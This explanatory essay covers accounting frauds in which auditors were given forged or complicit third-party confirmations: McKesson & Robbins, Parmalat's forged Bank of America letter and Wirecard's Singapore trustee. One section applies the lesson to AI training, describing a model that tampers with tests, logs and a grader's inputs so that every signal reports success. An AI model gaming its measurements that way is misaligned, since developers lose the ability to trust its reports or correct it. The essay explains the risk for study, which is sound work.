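# Accounting frauds that forged independent third-party confirmations, and what they imply for AI training signals

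## What an external confirmation is and how it can be corrupted

An external confirmation is a written answer that an auditor obtains directly from an outside party, such as a bank, a customer or a trustee, about a balance or transaction that a company claims. Nearly every audit involves this procedure, according to US regulators (Federal Register, 2023). In several large accounting frauds, including those at Parmalat in Italy and Wirecard in Germany, the confirmations were false, as were the companies' own records. In outline, the auditor found the same cash balance in the company's ledger, a bank statement and a letter from the bank, but the money did not exist.

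Agreement among three documents is strong evidence when each traces back separately to the bank's own records, but weak evidence when the same few people at the company could have written or arranged all of them. An auditor may not be able to tell from the documents which is the case.

### What an audit opinion promises

Managers prepare a company's financial statements, and the auditor gives an opinion on them. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the standards for audits of listed companies. Under the PCAOB's *AS 1000* (2024), an auditor may give a clean opinion only after gathering enough evidence to conclude that the statements present the company's position fairly "in all material respects", meaning roughly without errors large enough to matter to an investor. The auditor must first have "reasonable assurance" that the statements contain no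 such error, accidental or fraudulent. The PCAOB defines this as a high level of assurance, short of certainty.

Fraud accounts for part of the shortfall. Auditors rarely authenticate documents and are not trained as experts in authentication. Collusion can also lead an auditor who has done the work properly to accept false evidence. The PCAOB's fraud standard, *AS 2401*, gives the example of a false confirmation from a third party colluding with management.

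A single line on a balance sheet, such as "cash at bank, $50 million", contains several claims. The PCAOB's audit evidence standard, *AS 1105*, sorts such claims into five groups: that the asset exists on the stated date, that the company has rights to it, that the amount is right, that nothing is missing, and that the presentation is proper. The first, called the existence assertion, is most of what there is to check for an ordinary bank deposit. It also matters most to someone faking profits, because under double-entry bookkeeping an invented sale has to appear somewhere on the balance sheet, usually as an unpaid invoice or as cash. Invented cash can stay there for years without attracting the questions that unpaid invoices do as they age.

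Managers who want to deceive an auditor can alter the company's records, so the auditor needs more than those records to test the existence assertion. For this reason, the same PCAOB standard generally ranks evidence from a knowledgeable source independent of the company above evidence from inside it. It also ranks evidence that the auditor obtains directly above evidence that arrives through someone else, and originals above copies. A letter that the bank posts to the auditor ranks above a bank statement from the finance department's files, even if both give the same figure, because the company has not handled the letter. Under the standard, more evidence of the same type cannot make up for poor quality.

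The ranking depends on the source being independent and the answer reaching the auditor directly. The GAO (2009), the audit office of the US Congress, wrote to the PCAOB that research suggested practitioners might rely too heavily on confirmations because they assume the answers come from independent sources.

### One cash confirmation, step by step

Suppose that Northfield Tools, an invented manufacturer, reports $50 million in an account at the equally invented Coastal Bank.

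The auditor first chooses which item to confirm. If the company chose, it could hide one fictitious balance among twenty accounts by offering only the other nineteen. The auditor also decides how to word the request. It can state the figure and ask the bank to agree or disagree, or it can be a blank-form confirmation, which omits the amount so that the confirming party (the outside person or organisation the auditor asks) must supply it. A busy clerk may sign a stated figure without looking it up. A blank form prevents this, but fewer recipients answer it.

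The auditor next needs the name and address of someone at Coastal Bank who knows the account and has no reason to distort the answer. The easiest source is Northfield, but it is the company being audited and could supply a false contact. The 2009 text of ISA 505, the international standard on confirmations, which the GAO attached to its letter, therefore includes testing some or all of the addresses as part of the auditor's job. An auditor might compare the company's contact sheet with the bank's entry in a public register.

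Next, Northfield's managers usually sign the request, because a bank may refuse to discuss an account without the customer's authorisation. The auditor should then post the letter or submit it electronically without involving anyone at the company, so that no one can intercept or change it on the way.

The reply should go directly to the auditor in writing. A phone call does not count as a confirmation, although the auditor can use one to check whether the bank employee named in an email actually sent it. The PCAOB's *AS 2310* (2023), the current American standard on confirmation, lists some signs of interference: a reply from an address other than the one on the request, one with no signature, or one that includes nothing from the auditor's original letter. These signs are reasons to doubt a reply, but a careful forger will avoid all of them.

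Comparing the reply with the books is the simplest step. If Coastal Bank confirms the $50 million, the auditor records the agreement. If the bank gives a different figure, the auditor has to explain the discrepancy, which is called an exception. Many exceptions have innocent causes, such as a payment in transit at year-end or a clerical error, but some are the first sign of a misstatement.

If no reply comes, the auditor checks the address again, sends a second request, and if that also fails, looks for other evidence, for instance by viewing Northfield's balance directly on the bank's secure website. A shortage of replies can itself point to fraud. Auditors put little weight on "negative" requests, which ask the recipient to reply only if they disagree, because an unanswered one may mean either that the figure is right or that nobody read the request.

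### McKesson and Robbins

The American auditing profession treated writing to clients' customers as optional, though many auditors regarded it as good practice, until a scandal at McKesson & Robbins, a drug company listed on the New York Stock Exchange. The fraud came to light in December 1938, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, opened hearings the following month. The SEC (1940) published a summary of its 501-page report and later reprinted the summary in its *Accounting Series Releases* (1968).

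At the end of 1937 McKesson reported assets of more than $87 million, of which about $19 million were fictitious: $10 million of inventory, $9 million of receivables (money that customers owed) and $75,000 of cash. The company's president, F. Donald Coster, was really Philip Musica, who already had convictions for commercial fraud. Three of his brothers helped him under false names. One was assistant treasurer, another was head of shipping and warehousing, and the third ran the mailing addresses and bank accounts of dummy firms outside the company.

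The dummy firms simulated an entire trade in crude drugs. On paper, five Canadian suppliers sold the goods to McKesson and kept them in their own warehouses, W. W. Smith & Company sold them on to customers abroad, and Manning & Company, supposedly a private bank in Montreal, collected from the customers and paid the suppliers. In earlier years, real money also changed hands. The McKesson companies paid out roughly $24.8 million on these transactions, and all but about $2.9 million came back to them disguised as collections from customers or transfers from Manning.

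According to the American Institute of Accountants' (1939) summary of the testimony, the auditors, Price, Waterhouse & Co., had received confirmations of the stock from all five suppliers, by post, directly at their own offices. By March 1939 these appeared to be forgeries, as did Manning's monthly statements. The auditors had not written to the customers. The president had asked them not to, and they thought it unnecessary because the accounts looked healthy. There were more than 700 balances, no bad debts, and large collections soon after the year-end, though the evidence for the collections came from Manning.

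The scheme's one weak point was its customers, who were real foreign firms that had done no such business with McKesson. A letter to a genuine address would have reached someone with no reason to support the story. The SEC concluded that confirming the receivables and inspecting the stock should have exposed the overstatement. It did not think checking more paperwork would have helped, since the same staff would only have read "a larger volume of the same kinds of fictitious" documents. Price, Waterhouse & Co. argued that no practical system could stop a president who conspired with key employees and outsiders, and that such cases were too rare to justify the cost of guarding against them. The SEC rejected this argument for frauds of this size, holding that alert auditors should catch gross overstatements whatever the cause.

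The American practice of confirming receivables directly with debtors originated in a change to the profession's rules, made by October 1939. The first of the American Institute of Accountants' *Statements on auditing procedure, no. 1-24* (1948) made such confirmation "generally accepted auditing procedure" wherever it was practicable and reasonable and the receivables were a significant part of the assets.

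The same statement had a less famous rule for goods held by outside custodians. Auditors could accept a custodian's written confirmation, but if the amount was significant they had to make further inquiries. McKesson shows why the rule was needed. The case is usually cited in favor of confirmation, and letters to the real customers would probably have exposed the fraud, but the five Canadian suppliers were dummies and their letters only reassured the auditors. The SEC similarly said that when auditors knew an agent only through the one client, they had to establish the agent's reliability by completely independent methods. It also said that confirming a bank balance was not enough to show that the transactions behind it were real.

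### Four ways to corrupt the procedure

A fraudster can get a false confirmation into the auditor's file by attacking different steps of the procedure. In the invented examples below, Northfield does not have the $50 million this time.

In a forged reply, the fraudsters write the confirmation in the name of an honest party that never saw the request. For example, the auditor addresses the request correctly to Coastal Bank but leaves it in Northfield's outgoing post. The finance director takes it out, copies the bank's letterhead from an old statement, and faxes the auditor a letter confirming $50 million. This usually also requires a lapse in how the request is sent, because a request that reached the bank would produce a second, honest answer.

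A diverted request is a genuine request that reaches the fraudsters because they supplied or control the address. Northfield gives the auditor a contact sheet that lists a post-office box for Coastal Bank's "confirmations department", which Northfield's finance director rents. The auditor posts the request in person, and the reply comes back from that box. Later checks then help the fraudsters, because the reply's origin matches the address on the request.

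A complicit respondent is a real outside party that knowingly signs a false confirmation. For example, the auditor's letter reaches a manager at a real branch of Coastal Bank, who has taken money from Northfield and certifies a false balance. Like forgery, this corrupts the reply, but the address, stationery and signature are all genuine and only the content is false.

An invented counterparty is an outside party that exists only to support the fraud. Northfield's books now show the money at Meridian Trust, a company that the finance director's cousin registered last spring and gave an office, a website and someone to answer the telephone. Meridian promptly confirms the balance by post. The attack occurs at the first step, when the auditor picks an item to confirm and accepts the organisation named beside it as a genuine outsider. McKesson's Canadian suppliers were invented counterparties.

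Careful mailing helps a lot against some of these frauds and not at all against others. An auditor who looks up Coastal Bank's address independently and mails the letter personally prevents the request from being diverted and makes a reply much harder to forge. The bribed branch manager would still receive and sign the letter, though a request to the bank's head office might expose him. Even an independent search for Meridian's address leads to the cousin's office, so the auditor has to find out who owns the firm and whether anyone else uses it. A blank form guards against honest people who would confirm a figure without checking it, but it is little help in any of the four situations, because whoever fills in the amount already knows the figure in Northfield's books.

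Frauds can combine these methods. For instance, fraudsters who divert a request normally also write the reply in the bank's name. It makes sense to classify such a case by the step at which the auditor first lost control, because a better procedure would have had to start there.

### The same problem in training AI systems

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by scoring its attempts at a task and adjusting the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The score or other feedback it learns from is called the training signal. Developers often cannot observe directly whether the system did what they wanted, so they may combine several measurements. For a system that writes software, these could be a set of automated tests, a log of what the program did, and a rating by a second AI model. If the system can alter the test files, the log and the text that the second model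 reads, all three measurements can indicate success on a task that failed. This is called measurement tampering. It can happen without any intention to deceive, because training reinforces whatever scored well, including a change to the measurements. The developers are then in the same position as Northfield's auditor, with several sources that agree but were all accessible to the thing being checked.

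## Parmalat: the forged Bank of America letter

In 2003 the auditor of a Parmalat subsidiary accepted a letter on Bank of America stationery that confirmed about €3.95 billion in accounts that had never existed. Somebody at Parmalat had forged the bank's reply. Parmalat, a dairy group from near Parma, Italy, had 36,000 employees in thirty countries and went bankrupt that December. Much of the evidence about the fraud comes from regulators' allegations, investors' lawsuits and managers' confessions, and comparatively little from trial judgments.

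### What Bonlat was for

Calisto Tanzi founded Parmalat in 1961 and ran it until December 2003. In the 1990s the company borrowed heavily to expand, above all in South America. Kaplan, the federal judge hearing the American lawsuits, summarised investors' claims in *In re Parmalat Securities Litigation* (2009), including that Parmalat was losing about $320 million a year in South America by 1995. About €350 million also went to the Tanzi family's other businesses between 1997 and 2003, according to the SEC's *First Amended Complaint* of July 2004. Parmalat needed new loans to cover these losses and transfers, and lenders would have refused if they had seen the real figures.

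The SEC alleged that from about 1995 Parmalat hid its losses in shell companies it owned. The operating company transferred uncollectible debts to a shell at full value, so it never had to write them off. If a subsidiary lost money on exchange rates, a shell would record an invented currency contract with a matching gain.

Bonlat Financing Corporation, registered in the Cayman Islands, became the most important of these shells. The SEC dated its creation to 1998 and alleged that it started with about €1.5 billion of nonexistent assets from two older shells. Other accounts give 1999, when Parmalat had to replace its auditor. Italian law limited an audit firm to nine years with the same company, and the Italian member of the international accounting network Grant Thornton had audited Parmalat since 1990. A new auditor would have examined the old shells. The investors said that Parmalat's managers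 and Grant Thornton therefore moved the fictitious business to a new company that Grant Thornton could keep auditing.

Luciano Del Soldato, one of Parmalat's last finance directors, told Italian investigators that two Grant Thornton partners had advised the move. His statement appears in Storelli's *Corporate Governance Failures*, a 2005 law review article that draws on interrogations, court filings and a book by Italian journalists. The authorities detained two partners on that suspicion, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Judges Question Parmalat's Finance Directors, Auditor*. One of them, the head of the Italian firm, told the press that "it was we who were victims of grave fraud" (Taipei Times, 2003).

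Bonlat needed assets that appeared to come from outside the group because consolidated accounts treat a parent and its subsidiaries as one business. If Parmalat "sold" Bonlat something worthless for €100 million, Parmalat's claim on Bonlat and Bonlat's debt to Parmalat would cancel out in those accounts. For the €100 million to remain in the group's figures, Bonlat had to show an asset of that value that an outsider owed it or held for it.

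So the managers forged sales to outsiders. In the best-known one, Bonlat supposedly sold 300,000 tons of powdered milk to a Cuban state importer for $620 million. The importer was real, and a Parmalat subsidiary in Chile had a $700,000-a-month contract with it. The paperwork for the forged sale ran through a Singapore shell company. The switchboard operator at Parmalat's head office was listed as the shell company's chief executive without his knowledge.

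Bonlat had to show a bank account holding the proceeds of its invoices, or the unpaid invoices would have piled up. Fausto Tonna, the finance director until March 2003, said that the choice of Bank of America was random and that his staff made the bank's documents with a scanner, a computer and a printer. According to Storelli, each quarter staff estimated how much debt Bonlat had built up, checked what results the group wanted to report, and produced papers to fit. Bonlat's documents agreed with its ledger because the same people had made both to match a target.

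The SEC put Bonlat's worthless assets at about $2 billion at the end of 2001 and $7 billion a year later. Tonna testified that he and his colleagues had begun to worry about the size of the Bonlat account, and that in 2002 they set up a second Cayman vehicle, an investment fund called Epicurum. Bonlat transferred about €500 million of claims on the Tanzi family's struggling travel companies to the fund, and Parmalat recorded an investment in the fund in return. The fund's nominal capital was $50,000, according to the Corte di Cassazione (2011), Italy's highest court of appeal. Epicurum was an invented counterparty, unlike Bank of America, a real bank that knew nothing about Bonlat's account.

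### The letter of 6 March 2003

Bonlat's books for the end of 2002 showed €3.95 billion of cash and securities at Bank of America in New York. In its first *Complaint*, filed on 29 December 2003, the SEC alleged that the auditors had relied on a forged confirmation when they certified those books.

American Banker's *A Banker's Roadmap to the Parmalat Scandal*, published a few weeks after the collapse, gives the fullest description of the letter. Bonlat told Grant Thornton that it had three accounts at Bank of America and authorised the auditors to verify them. Grant Thornton prepared a request, and about three months later a reply arrived, dated 6 March. It listed a demand deposit of $336 million and two securities deposits, of $849 million and $3.54 billion. The deposits total about $4.7 billion, slightly less than the $4.9 billion at which the SEC valued €3.95 billion. Exchange rates may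 explain the difference.

The letter carried the signature of Agnes Belgrave, who worked at the New York office where the request had supposedly been sent. She denied signing it. The bank said it had never received a request and that the accounts had never existed.

Nobody has established publicly who mailed the request. American Banker reported that it was unclear whether Grant Thornton sent it or let the Parmalat unit do so. If Grant Thornton handed it to the client, against normal practice, the request probably never left the company, and the company wrote the answer. If Grant Thornton mailed it, the letter went to a wrong address, got lost, or reached the bank. The bank had a reason to deny receiving it, since it would have shared the blame for ignoring a request. Still, Belgrave's denial fits the bank's account, and nobody has produced an honest reply from that spring.

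Investors claimed in their class action that Grant Thornton had failed to send confirmation requests "on at least eight occasions" in its audits of Parmalat subsidiaries, according to The Independent's *'Immense chasm of debts' at Parmalat travel firm*. If true, the missing Bank of America request would be part of a pattern, but the claim comes from one side in a lawsuit.

The SEC also alleged that Parmalat forged statements for the account. If so, Bonlat's ledger, its bank statements and the Bank of America letter all came from Parmalat.

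### One letter in two audits

In 1999 Deloitte's Italian firm became Parmalat's group auditor, the firm that gives the opinion on the consolidated accounts. A group auditor can leave some subsidiaries to other firms and rely on their work. Grant Thornton continued to audit most of the offshore companies, and its audits covered up to 49 per cent of the group's assets, according to The CFO's *Parmalat*.

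Grant Thornton accepted the letter and certified Bonlat's accounts for 2002. Parmalat added Bonlat's figures to those of its other subsidiaries, and Deloitte approved the total, relying extensively on what Grant Thornton had reported. The same false balance of €3.95 billion then appeared in the half-year accounts for June 2003, which Parmalat showed to American investors. The investors put it at almost 40 per cent of the group's assets, according to the summary published by the Stanford Securities Class Action Clearinghouse.

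How much Deloitte should have done is disputed. Unnamed auditors told The CFO that Deloitte had not checked the Bank of America accounts. The Independent reported that Parmalat's new management later sued, claiming that Deloitte "did nothing to verify" that Bonlat was genuine or that the money existed. Management also accused Deloitte's Italian firm of ignoring warnings about Bonlat from Deloitte offices abroad. Deloitte denied negligence and complicity. Storelli thinks the case against Deloitte is weaker than the case against Grant Thornton, because Parmalat executives testified that they had built Bonlat to hide transactions from Deloitte, and because Deloitte's later refusal to approve some figures started the collapse.

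Whoever was at fault, the second audit opinion added no new evidence about the cash. According to Storelli, rating agencies also trusted the audited accounts, and banks and bond buyers relied on the ratings. Standard & Poor's kept Parmalat's debt at investment grade until 9 December 2003. The two audits, the good rating and the backing of several large banks all depended heavily on one letter for evidence of the cash, though an investor might have counted them as four separate reasons for confidence.

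### The second question

Some public evidence gave reason to doubt that the cash existed, without relying on any confirmation. Parmalat kept borrowing although it claimed to have billions in the bank. Philip Middleton, a consultant at Ernst & Young, pointed out in The CFO that the company reportedly earned €75 million a year on its €3.9 billion of deposits and paid €400 million in interest on its debts. Parmalat's explanations were also hard to reconcile with its later books. In April 2001 it told American investors that most of its cash was in "solid European jurisdictions". By the end of 2002 most of it was supposedly in New York, in the name of a Cayman company.

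Consob, the Italian securities regulator, tightened its surveillance of Parmalat in early 2003, but it put most of its questions to Parmalat itself, which was lying. On 22 September it formally demanded documents about the money at Bank of America and Parmalat's valuation of Epicurum, according to the Corte di Cassazione. Consob's president, Lamberto Cardia, later told parliament that the regulator had sent Parmalat some 60 inquiries between July and early December and had received "increasingly vague" answers. The figure of 60 comes from NBC News Clone's *Bank of America denies holding account*, a copy of a press report, while Rossi (2004), in the newspaper *l'Unità*, reports that Cardia counted 75 interventions in all.

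Parmalat's investment in Epicurum was the first part of the fraud to fail. Deloitte declined to approve Epicurum's value on 31 October 2003, according to Storelli, or on 11 November, according to the SEC. Parmalat promised to cash in the investment but admitted on 8 December that it could not. The next day Tanzi and his son Stefano met a New York private equity firm about a possible buyout. The SEC alleged that when one of the visitors remarked on Parmalat's large cash balance, Stefano Tanzi replied that the cash was not there and that the company had only €500 million. The firm insisted on public disclosure and broke off the talks when the Tanzis would not agree.

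Under pressure from Consob, Grant Thornton wrote to Bank of America again. The bank replied with a three-line fax saying it had "no current account relationship" with Bonlat and disowning the letter of 6 March, as reported in Accountancy Age's *Auditor caught up in Parmalat black hole*. Grant Thornton said it told Consob and the prosecutors immediately.

Published accounts give five different dates for the bank's denial. The best supported is Wednesday 17 December 2003, which Parmalat itself gave, according to a Taipei Times report (2003) four days later. Some accounts use Friday 19 December, when Parmalat made the denial public in a statement that DairyReporter's *More revelations plunge Parmalat deeper into crisis* (2003) quotes at length.

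An anonymous judicial source told Reuters that the bank's representative in Italy had an employee call New York on 12 December and learned that the account did not exist. The source cited seized emails and an employee's testimony, according to the story, which NBC News Clone reproduces as *Bank of America aware of Parmalat's woes*. If this is right, some of the bank's staff knew five days before Grant Thornton did.

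The two remaining dates are poorly supported. Storelli dates the fax to 9 December in his introduction, but later in the article he says the bank's answer arrived on 19 December. *The CFO* claims that the bank told Grant Thornton "as early as last November". It gives no source, its own timeline gives 19 December, and the claim would mean that Grant Thornton kept the news to itself for weeks.

Once Grant Thornton's question reached Bank of America, the bank's short answer was enough to end the fraud, without anyone having to spot a flaw in the forgery. The same answer in March would have made it much harder for Parmalat to borrow over the following months. It placed €300 million of bonds in June and €420 million in July, and announced another €350 million in September.

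This worked because Bank of America was a real bank, kept records of its customers and had no wish to protect this lie. It was not entirely detached, since a former manager in its Milan office later confessed to taking more than €20 million in commissions from Parmalat, according to Time's *How It All Went So Sour*. But the confession concerned financing deals, and the denial of the account came from New York. A letter to Epicurum would probably have produced a friendly confirmation of the €500 million. One case also can't establish how often auditors would ask twice unprompted, since Grant Thornton did so only when a regulator was pressing it and Parmalat was already short of cash.

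### How large the hole was

The Bank of America account was only part of the loss. Estimates of the total grew as investigators worked through the books, and they do not all measure the same thing.

| Source | What it measures | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| SEC, December 2003 | Overstatement of assets at the end of 2002 | At least €3.95 billion |
| The CFO | Shortfall, according to Tanzi and to prosecutors | €8 billion (Tanzi); up to €10 billion (prosecutors) |
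| Los Angeles Times | Missing money, according to Tanzi and to prosecutors | Up to $10 billion (Tanzi); up to $12.5 billion (prosecutors) |
| Storelli, citing the accountants PricewaterhouseCoopers | Debt in September 2003 | €14.3 billion, against €1.82 billion declared |
| SEC, July 2004 | Debt in September 2003 | At least €14.3 billion, against €6.4 billion reported |
| SEC, July 2004 | Net worth in September 2003 | Minus €11.2 billion, against plus €2.1 billion reported |
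| Kaplan, repeating the investors' complaint | Overstatement of net assets | $16.4 billion |

The two figures for declared debt probably differ because the lower one subtracts the cash that Parmalat claimed to have. If so, the invented deposit both inflated the group's assets and made its debts look smaller. According to the SEC's later figures, Parmalat had overstated its net worth by about €13.3 billion. The Bank of America balance was less than a third of that, but once the bank denied it, nobody could trust the rest of the accounts.

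### What the courts decided

The clearest findings are against Parmalat's own managers. A judge in Milan sentenced Tonna to two and a half years in June 2005, the longest of eleven sentences that day. Tanzi later received ten years for his part in the fraud, according to Courthouse News' *Parmalat Suits Against BofA, Auditor Dismissed*.

The SEC's allegations against Parmalat never went to trial. Its first complaint accused the company of misleading American investors while offering them $100 million of notes in 2003, and asked for a substantial fine. The amended complaint covered sales of more than $1 billion of debt from 1997 onwards. Parmalat settled on the day the SEC filed it, without admitting or denying the allegations. The settlement included a permanent injunction against further violations and changes to the company's governance, including a board with a majority of independent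 directors (SEC, 2004).

The investors' class action produced an important ruling on Deloitte but no verdict on its audit. Deloitte's international organisation and its American firm argued that they could not be liable for the Italian firm's conduct. In January 2009 Kaplan rejected the argument that a recent Supreme Court decision had abolished this kind of liability. For that motion, nobody contested whether the Italian firm had itself broken the law. The investors eventually settled with Parmalat, auditors, banks and others. Their lawyers report different totals. Cohen Milstein's *Past Cases* gives more than $90 million, and Grant & Eisenhofer's *Representative Cases* gives over $110 million.

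Enrico Bondi, whom the Italian government appointed to run the insolvent company, sued both audit networks and Bank of America. He sought $10 billion from the bank, which argued that a company that took part in a fraud cannot sue others over it, as JURIST reported in *Bank of America asks federal court to dismiss Parmalat suit* (2004). The bank paid $100 million in July 2009 to settle one of his suits.

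That September, Kaplan dismissed three more suits against the bank and Grant Thornton on much the same ground. He reasoned that Parmalat's managers had raised money by fraud and spent it on the company's business, even if they meant to steal some of it, so the company could not present itself as merely their victim. Because this reasoning concerned Parmalat's right to recover damages, Kaplan did not have to decide whether Grant Thornton knew that the letter was false or who had posted the request. In August 2011 he was still ruling on whether the cases belonged in his court, according to the docket in Justia's *Bondi v. Grant Thornton International*.

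## Wirecard: escrow balances confirmed by a trustee who held nothing

Wirecard, a payments company based near Munich, claimed to have cash held by a trustee in Singapore. When its auditor, Ernst & Young (EY), asked the trustee how much he held, he confirmed the balances that Wirecard's managers had given him, although he held nothing. He was a complicit respondent, a real party who knowingly lied, unlike the bank in the Parmalat case, whose honest answer ended the fraud once the auditor's question reached it. Wirecard filed for insolvency in June 2020, shortly after disclosing that €1.9 billion of its cash probably did not exist.

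### A business that partners ran

Much of the public information about the business behind this cash comes from EY's working papers. In spring 2021 a committee of the German parliament appointed Martin Wambach and three other auditors to examine them. Their findings, usually called the Wambach report, are in Rödl & Partner's *Bericht über die Ergebnisse des Ermittlungsauftrags* and two addenda. The team relied on what EY had documented, worked to tight deadlines, and did not judge any audit as a whole.

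When a shopper pays by card, a firm called an acquirer collects the money from the card network, takes a fee and passes the rest to the merchant. It holds back some of the money for a while, because it has to refund the shopper if the merchant fails to deliver and cannot pay. Wirecard owned a bank that did this work, but it told EY that it had passed some merchants to outside acquirers. Some of these merchants sold pornography, gambling or dating services, and Wirecard could have lost its Visa licence if it handled too many of them. Others were in places where its bank had no licence.

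Three partners supposedly handled these payments: Al Alam in Dubai, PayEasy in the Philippines, and Senjo (formerly Rising Sun) in Singapore. The merchants had contracts with the partners, not Wirecard, which earned a commission for introducing and looking after the merchants. In 2014, this business already accounted on paper for half of Wirecard's revenue and three-quarters of its operating profit before depreciation.

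In an example from an EY memo, a merchant pays a fee of 5, of which the partner keeps 2. Wirecard records revenue of 5, a cost of 2, and a claim of 3 on the partner. The contract required the partner to pay that 3 within six to nine months.

In practice little of it arrived. Wirecard had promised to cover the partners' losses if merchants failed, and the partners could demand security for the promise. For subscription sites and other businesses that charge in advance, the security was 33 per cent of a year's prepayments. When a commission fell due, Wirecard and the partner relabelled it as security. The partner had to pay out only when

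*unpaid commissions + security already built up > security required*

As Wirecard grew quickly, the security held in escrow grew along with its reported profits, so it could report rising profits for years while receiving almost no cash. The losses that the security was meant to cover never came. In its files for 2014 to 2018, EY repeatedly recorded, in identical wording, that management had identified no such liabilities.

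In 2015 Wirecard added escrow accounts, in which a trustee holds money on behalf of others. The partners would now pay the security in cash to Citadelle Corporate Services, a Singapore firm that would hold it for Wirecard. The arrangement explained how Wirecard could have earned the money without ever having it in its own bank accounts.

The escrow arrangement also let Wirecard report a doubtful claim as cash on its balance sheet. EY at first concluded that the money was too restricted to count as cash, but then changed its view, reasoning that Wirecard could replace the deposit with a bank guarantee within three months. Rödl & Partner found no evidence in EY's audit file that any bank would have provided one.

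### Who supplied the evidence

EY tested each part of this story, but most of its evidence came from the partners, the trustee or a few senior managers at Wirecard. The most important of these managers were Jan Marsalek, the chief operating officer; Oliver Bellenhaus, who ran the Dubai subsidiary; and Stephan von Erffa, the head of accounting.

| What EY tested | Main evidence in its files | Who supplied it |
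|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Unsigned statements without invoice numbers | The partners |
| Money the partners owed | Balance confirmations | The partners |
| The partners' ability to pay | Mostly unaudited summary figures; memos on why Wirecard had chosen them | The partners; Marsalek |
| Existence of customers | Screenshots of test purchases | The partners' payment systems |
| Cash in escrow | Balance confirmations | Citadelle and the partners |

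Citadelle had close ties to Senjo, one of the partners. EY's 2016 background check on Senjo listed an R. Shanmugaratnam as company secretary. Citadelle's director, who had the same name and identity number, had signed one of its confirmations that May. An officer of Senjo was therefore certifying that Senjo had paid. Rödl & Partner found no sign that EY followed this up, either then or when his name came up again in the 2018 audit.

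For the end of 2014, the three partners confirmed that they owed Wirecard a total of €128.4 million, exactly matching its books. EY also wrote to a selection of other customers, who supposedly owed €11.3 million, but got confirmations for only a tenth of that amount. The partners' exact match does not prove fraud by itself, because an honest debtor with good records would also match. In the next three years, most of the partners' figures differed from Wirecard's at first, but every difference turned out to be a shift between money owed and money in escrow, which left the total unchanged.

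Evidence from outside the group was much less reassuring. In March 2015 EY's German fraud specialists asked their Philippine colleagues to find PayEasy. The colleagues went to its address and learned that it had moved out. Its website did not work and its telephone was always busy. The companies regulator could confirm that it was registered but not whether it was still active, and the file does not settle the question. A credit agency reported that Al Alam had sales of $3 million in 2016, while the company's own figures for that year were in the hundreds of millions.

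The payments that did reach Wirecard were unusual too. On 30 December 2014 a Singapore company paid €23 million on PayEasy's behalf. EY noted that the payer was an unknown third party but recorded no further work. Al Alam paid most of its share between 2015 and 2017 by cheque. The cheques were drawn on accounts at Wirecard's own bank and had German text, which is odd for a company in Dubai.

Rödl & Partner suggested that EY could have bypassed the partners and written directly to the merchants. The merchants had no reason to support the company's false claims, and neither did the supposed customers at McKesson & Robbins.

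### The honest answer of March 2016

EY wrote to Citadelle on 23 February 2016 to ask for the end-of-2015 balances of all accounts that Citadelle held for Wirecard and its subsidiaries, according to *2 men convicted of falsifying accounts linked to collapsed payments company Wirecard* (Alkhatib, 2025), a Straits Times report on the Singapore trial. EY seems to have left the amounts for Citadelle to fill in.

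In late March Shanmugaratnam replied in writing that "there was no monies of Wirecard AG or any of its subsidiaries" in Citadelle's accounts on that date. A Financial Times report carried by The Irish Times called the reply an accident and blamed poor coordination between people in Singapore, Dubai and Munich. If the request did omit the figures, that may have contributed, since the request would not have reminded him what to confirm.

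On 29 March EY asked Wirecard to "clarify the matter". Bellenhaus later testified that the trustee's reply had "caused a lot of action" inside the company. Von Erffa told EY by email that Citadelle had only meant "direct cash", as opposed to "trustee cash", and that EY would surely get a second confirmation. "They always work on this in two departments," he wrote. A senior employee in Wirecard's finance department later told prosecutors that they did not know what "direct cash" meant.

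Shanmugaratnam sent the second answer the same day, emailing EY three letters on Citadelle's letterhead, each confirming an escrow account of between €30 million and a little over €66 million. He had copied the wording from a document that Marsalek had sent him that month. EY's German office acknowledged receipt within hours. The Irish Times put the total at €150 million, the amount in Wirecard's books.

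EY had two written statements from the same man that contradicted each other. It rightly treated the first as an exception, but raised it with the company under audit. That let Wirecard supply an explanation and arrange for a new confirmation to fit it. Asking the bank that supposedly held the money would have given EY a third source, which neither Wirecard nor Citadelle controlled.

### The later letters

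The process went more smoothly after that. On 23 May 2016 Bellenhaus emailed Shanmugaratnam to ask for confirmation of another €41.5 million, and supplied the text to use. This time the finished letters went back to Bellenhaus. One of them, dated 25 May, credited the €41.5 million to Al Alam in an account that otherwise belonged to Senjo. A later letter named a different Wirecard subsidiary as the owner.

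EY's files contain PDFs of two more Citadelle letters, both dated 2 December 2016. The parliamentary investigators opened them on EY's computers with the standard software. When they hovered over the signature or the company stamp, the name "Oliver" appeared. Someone had pasted the signatures and stamps in as images, and in one letter the investigators could drag them around the page. The embedded data dated the stamps to mid-February 2017, more than ten weeks after the date on the letters.

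Oliver Bellenhaus gave the judges in Munich an account consistent with this. He said that in later years he made bank statements and balance confirmations on Citadelle's behalf himself, and that Citadelle forwarded them to EY. The trustee was still a complicit respondent, but by then he was mostly lending his name and email account rather than writing the documents.

Rödl & Partner listed other defects visible without technical skill. Citadelle's letterhead gave a company email address on some letters and a Yahoo address on others. The letters used the English date format until Citadelle changed its stationery at the end of 2016, and the German format afterwards. The letters for the 2015 and 2016 audits were addressed to Wirecard companies rather than to the auditor, as they should have been, and the file does not show that EY received them directly. The Singapore evidence partly fills that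 gap. According to it, Shanmugaratnam emailed the three letters of March 2016 straight to EY.

In March 2017 James O'Sullivan, a British businessman and friend of Marsalek, got Shanmugaratnam to issue five more letters. Prosecutors described O'Sullivan as the middleman between the trustee and the Wirecard managers. He was also an important customer of Citadelle, which did secretarial work for 30 of his companies, including Senjo Group.

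EY had other concerns about Wirecard that month. On 29 March it warned the company that it would qualify its opinion on the 2016 accounts unless it quickly received evidence on more than 20 open points, many of them about a whistleblower's fraud allegations. According to Rödl & Partner, EY received mainly spoken and written statements from the management board, and it gave the group a clean opinion a week later.

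Shanmugaratnam issued 13 false letters between March 2016 and April 2018, for a total of more than €1.1 billion, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Two Individuals Convicted And Sentenced For Falsification Of Accounts* (2026). The letters covered three financial years, so the total probably counts some of the supposed money more than once.

### The brother's company

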